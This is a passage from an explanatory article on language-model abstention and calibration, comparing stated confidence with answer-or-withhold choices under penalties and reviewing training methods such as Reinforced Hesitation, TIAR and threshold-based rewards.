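Inaccurate confidence reports explain why thresholding stated confidence gave poor scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but they don't easily explain the flat abstention rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal estimate. But for GPT-5-nano's choices to follow the rule at a penalty of 100, its internal estimate would have to be above 99% on nearly every question it answered, while its stated confidence averaged about 51%.

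A fixed criterion would explain why the penalty has no effect, because a model that always declines below 60% confidence will decline the same questions at every penalty. A habit of answering has a similar effect on the totals, but a model with this habit answers even when it states very low confidence. The habit seems the better explanation for Gemini 3 Flash, which declined almost no questions after reflecting on its chances, but it can't explain GPT-4o's caution in the trivia tests. Different models' choices probably depart from their stated confidence for different reasons.

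A model that acts on its estimates can still look inconsistent if its stated confidence and its choice come from separate prompts. For example, if one conversation leads the model to 80% and another to 50%, a report from the first will seem inconsistent with a choice from the second. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before. The models' decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from probabilities that followed different reasoning.

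This may explain part of the gap in the betting study, where the models stated their beliefs and placed their bets in different conversations. It can't explain the RiskEval results, because the models there gave their answers and confidence in the same reply.

### A procedure that separates the causes

The tester can distinguish these causes by keeping the answer fixed and varying how and when the model judges it.

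1. Collect one forced answer to each of 300 questions. Show the model this answer in every later prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they asked for confidence ratings. The model then can't improve its answer while deciding whether to give it, and the tester gets a confidence rating for withheld answers too.

2. In new conversations, ask for the confidence alone, and ask whether to give or withhold the answer at penalties of 1/3, 1, 3 and 9, which cover break-even probabilities from 25% to 90%.

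3. At each penalty, also ask both questions in one conversation, with the confidence first in one version and the choice first in another. Repeat the separate confidence question once, and the separate choice once at one penalty, to measure ordinary variation. This comes to 16 prompts per question, or 4,800 in all.

4. Use half the questions to find how often answers at each level of stated confidence are right. Replace the stated figures with these rates for the other half, and check whether the choices now follow the rule more closely.

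| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate report | Choices follow the rule more closely after the correction |
| Fixed criterion | The model withholds the same low-confidence answers at every penalty |
| Habit of answering | The model gives nearly every answer, even at low confidence and a penalty of 9 |
| Separate prompts | Repeated ratings differ, and choices agree better with ratings from the same conversation |

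More than one cause may be present, so the tester should measure the size of each effect. If the model answers nearly every question, the tester can supply the probability, as Moon did, to check whether the model can apply a threshold at all.

A model's choices may agree better with its stated confidence within one conversation simply because the model makes its second reply fit its first. The tester can check for this by using the forced answers. If stating its confidence first makes the model withhold more wrong answers but no more right ones, doing so has helped it use information about its errors. If it withholds more of both in equal proportion, it has only become more cautious.

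## Testing models that were trained to abstain

Some developers train their models to abstain, which makes the reward-learning objection more pressing. A model that was rewarded in training for declining questions about obscure prizes may keep declining the Rosenblatt question even after an update has taught it the winner.

However, researchers who run the training themselves know exactly what they rewarded, so they can check what the model learned from it.

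### One penalty, one policy

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The program usually grades replies as right or wrong, which rewards guessing. After finding that stating penalties in a prompt barely affected models, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ.

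They first trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The copy with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copies with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. The copy with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

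These copies could have learned to decline puzzles that look hard. The researchers defined hard puzzles by their nested conditions and "if and only if" statements, which are visible in the text. They also cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, a limit that about 90% of replies to hard puzzles reached before training, and an unfinished reply lost half of λ. A model could therefore do well by declining any puzzle full of "if and only if", without checking its own reasoning.

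Repeating declined puzzles could help test this. On one attempt, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% of the puzzles right and declined 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle until the model answered, up to a total of 64 attempts, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%, so about 79% of the answers gained by repeating were right. A tester could compare this with the model's accuracy when forced to answer on the attempts it declined. If far fewer than 79% of those forced answers were right, the model was distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same puzzle, which a rule based on the puzzle's appearance can't do.

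Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult maths problems. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score per problem at λ = 1 | Score per problem at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
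| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each penalty produced a different policy. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lost about 1 right answer per 100 problems and avoided 5 wrong ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 lost 19 right answers and avoided only 2.5 wrong ones, so the model would have got about 88% of the extra declined problems right. Declining them still improved the score at a penalty of 10, where an answer needs a 91% chance of being right to break even, but it would lower the score at a penalty of 1.

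A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient than five separate ones. The researchers trained such a model on the same five penalties, chosen at random for each problem. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty went from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as random noise in the rewards during training, so the model learned something close to a single policy for the average penalty.

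### The break-even point in the rewards

A tester who knows a model's training rewards can work out the criterion they encourage. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty is therefore 1, and the break-even probability is 50%. A model that learned this criterion perfectly would answer too often in a test with a penalty of 9, where the break-even probability is 90%.

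*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed how strongly this scheme rewards abstaining. The model writes eight replies to each training question, and the training algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each one. This is the reply's reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. TIAR then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of every reply that abstained, where q is the share of attempted answers that were right.

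Suppose one reply is right, three are wrong and four abstain. Then q is 25%, and TIAR raises the advantage of abstaining from about 0.4 to 0.9. If three are right and one is wrong, TIAR lowers it from about −0.4 to −0.9. The researchers add this term after calculating the advantages because a higher reward for abstaining would also raise the group's average and weaken the training signal from the few right answers to a hard question.

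Pan and colleagues object that the original rewards fix the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. But their adjustment is zero at 50%, positive below it and negative above it, so it reinforces the same threshold. A tester should therefore expect models trained with either method to abstain at the same threshold.

The evidence that TIAR improves abstention is weak. It beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should often decline. Two equally good methods could easily produce that split, and the researchers trained each model only once. Many of the questions have false premises or lack necessary information, so a model can decline them without knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

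### Training with a stated threshold

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training a model to follow a threshold with filtering its answers afterwards. They stated a threshold t in the prompt and trained Qwen3-14B with rewards of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These rewards are the penalty scale's payoffs multiplied by 1 − t, so answering breaks even when the probability of being right is t. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85.

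For the filter, the original model answered every question and then judged whether its answer was true or false. The researchers used 500 other questions to turn the probability of "True" into a calibrated chance of being right, and showed an answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold. They also trained a separate copy of the model, called the selector, to judge 8,000 answers that they had marked right or wrong. The table gives coverage on the same 200 TriviaQA questions.

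| | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 78% | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Trained, with rewards that depend on t | 30% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Trained, with rewards fixed at t = 0.75 | 46% | 48% | 44% | 43% |
| Calibrated filter | 47% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Selector | 46% | 34% | 10% | 1% |

Training made the model abstain much more often but hardly made it more responsive to the threshold. Coverage fell about as much when the rewards didn't depend on the threshold as when they did.

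Terven and colleagues point out a difficulty with this kind of training, which compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. Suppose six of eight replies are right, two are wrong and none abstains. At t = 0.60, a right reply earns 0.4, which is 0.29 above the average of the other seven. At t = 0.90, it earns only 0.1, but every other reply's reward also falls by 0.3, so it is still 0.29 above their average. The model therefore learns the same thing from this question at either threshold. With the rewards in Reinforced Hesitation, a higher penalty would widen the gap between right and wrong replies, but the model still couldn't learn to abstain from a group of replies that included no abstentions. The researchers don't claim that this explains their results.

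On the full set of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the selector scored an average of 0.042 points per question at the two new thresholds. The calibrated filter scored 0.024, and the model trained with threshold-dependent rewards scored 0.009. The selector beat the filter in all three training runs, but the differences between methods for training the answering model changed direction from run to run. Each run used only 504 questions, so these results don't rule out better training.

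The selector learned from thousands of marked answers, so it could have succeeded by learning which questions are hard. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the answering model knows what it knows. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the calibrated filter, the selector and all the trained models scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

### Two training thresholds or four

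Moon instead trained OLMo 3 to imitate example replies. For each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions, Moon used the model's judgement of its own answer to estimate the chance that it would answer correctly. Some examples set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the reply was an answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" if it didn't. In examples with no threshold, the reply was always an answer. Moon then tested the model on 1,000 other questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

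| Questions answered | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Rule used to write the examples | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although the lower threshold should have made it answer more. One possible cause is that its training examples contained an answer about half the time at one threshold and only 3.3% of the time at the other, 0.9. Examples at just these two thresholds may have been too little for the model to learn how often to answer at thresholds in between.

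The trained model's abstention also depended on the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 93%, close to the original model's 97% with the same instruction. When Moon stated point penalties instead of a probability, the trained model answered about 36% of the questions at a penalty of 1 and 39% at a penalty of 4.

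Training at four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, including at thresholds the model hadn't seen, and the model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% after training at two. The model also beat always abstaining at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. But at 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining, and the brevity instruction still made it answer 93% of questions. Moon ran this training only once and used 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

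Qwen2.5-7B did better with just two training thresholds. At 0.75, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.088 points per question on the penalty scale, compared with −0.054 before training. Its training examples were more varied, since 29% of those at 0.9 contained an answer. This result also comes from a single training run and a test of 500 questions.

### Training by bets

Training can also base a model's reward partly on its stated confidence, as if the model were placing a bet. A reward based on the Brier score, for instance, is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right, whereas gains and losses proportional to the stated confidence encourage extreme reports.

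Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a reward of this kind, following a method called RLCR, and accepted its maths answers when its stated confidence reached the break-even probability. They compared it with the models trained for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, the model trained for that penalty scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems than the RLCR model. At a penalty of 10, the model trained for that penalty scored 18.6 points more.

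Coarse confidence reports probably explain much of that gap. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% hardly changed the share of answers the filter rejected, but raising it to 91% increased that share from 13% to 55%. The model must therefore have stated a confidence between 83% and 91% on about four answers in ten, and almost never between 67% and 83%. *Rewarding Doubt* also trains stated confidence, but on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, according to Mohamadi and colleagues. That scale can't separate a 91% chance from a 95% one.

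Training can even remove the variation that makes confidence useful. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its estimated chance of being right, using example figures instead of bets. In two of three runs, the model learned to give 29% as its estimate for about 99% of its answers. Its average confidence became more accurate, but the estimates no longer helped anyone choose between answers. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced 14 different values, and accepting answers rated above 75% did better than always abstaining. Testers should therefore check a trained model's calibration, how many different values it uses, and whether those values separate right answers from wrong ones.

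### Telling a difficulty rule from self-knowledge

Testing a model at thresholds left out of its training shows whether it learned to use the threshold or only memorized what to do with a few prompts. But a model can rank questions by how hard they look, answer fewer of them at higher thresholds, and pass, so this check can't establish self-knowledge.

Rewording the prompt, for example by adding a harmless instruction about length, tests whether abstention depends on the prompt's form. A failure like OLMo 3's shows that the learned abstention policy is fragile, but the model may still have information about its errors.

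Testing a model on new subjects can show whether it learned rules about the topics in its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues report that models trained on one set of medical questions kept their different levels of caution on another, though this is a fairly easy test because both sets cover medicine. A tester should measure sensitivity and criterion separately, because one can carry over without the other. When Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, its area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, so its ranking of answers mostly carried over. But its estimates of the chance that an answer was right did not, and it accepted too many wrong answers to do better than always abstaining.

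The most specific check uses labels from another model. Moon trained a second version of OLMo 3 on examples that kept its own answers but used Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chances of being correct to decide which questions to answer. The number of answers at each threshold stayed the same. The second version should have chosen worse if the original training had taught OLMo 3 to recognize what it knows itself, but it chose just as well as the first.

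OLMo 3's choices were better than a rule based on surface features such as a subject's popularity, but no better than one based on other models' accuracy. Moon therefore concluded that OLMo 3 had learned a "difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge". For Qwen2.5-7B, training on its own labels worked slightly but clearly better than training on OLMo 3's. This is better evidence of private information, though Qwen2.5-7B may only have learned which subjects it is weak in.

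Combining the last two checks would address that possibility. A researcher could train one version of a model on its own labels and another on a second model's labels, using only history and science questions, and then test both on sport. Neither version could have learned during this training which sports questions the model tends to get wrong. If the version trained on its own labels still made better choices about which questions to answer at the same coverage, shared difficulty and memorized weak subjects would both be poor explanations. A tester who can't retrain the model can still compare its choices on new subjects with those of a rule based on other models' accuracy.
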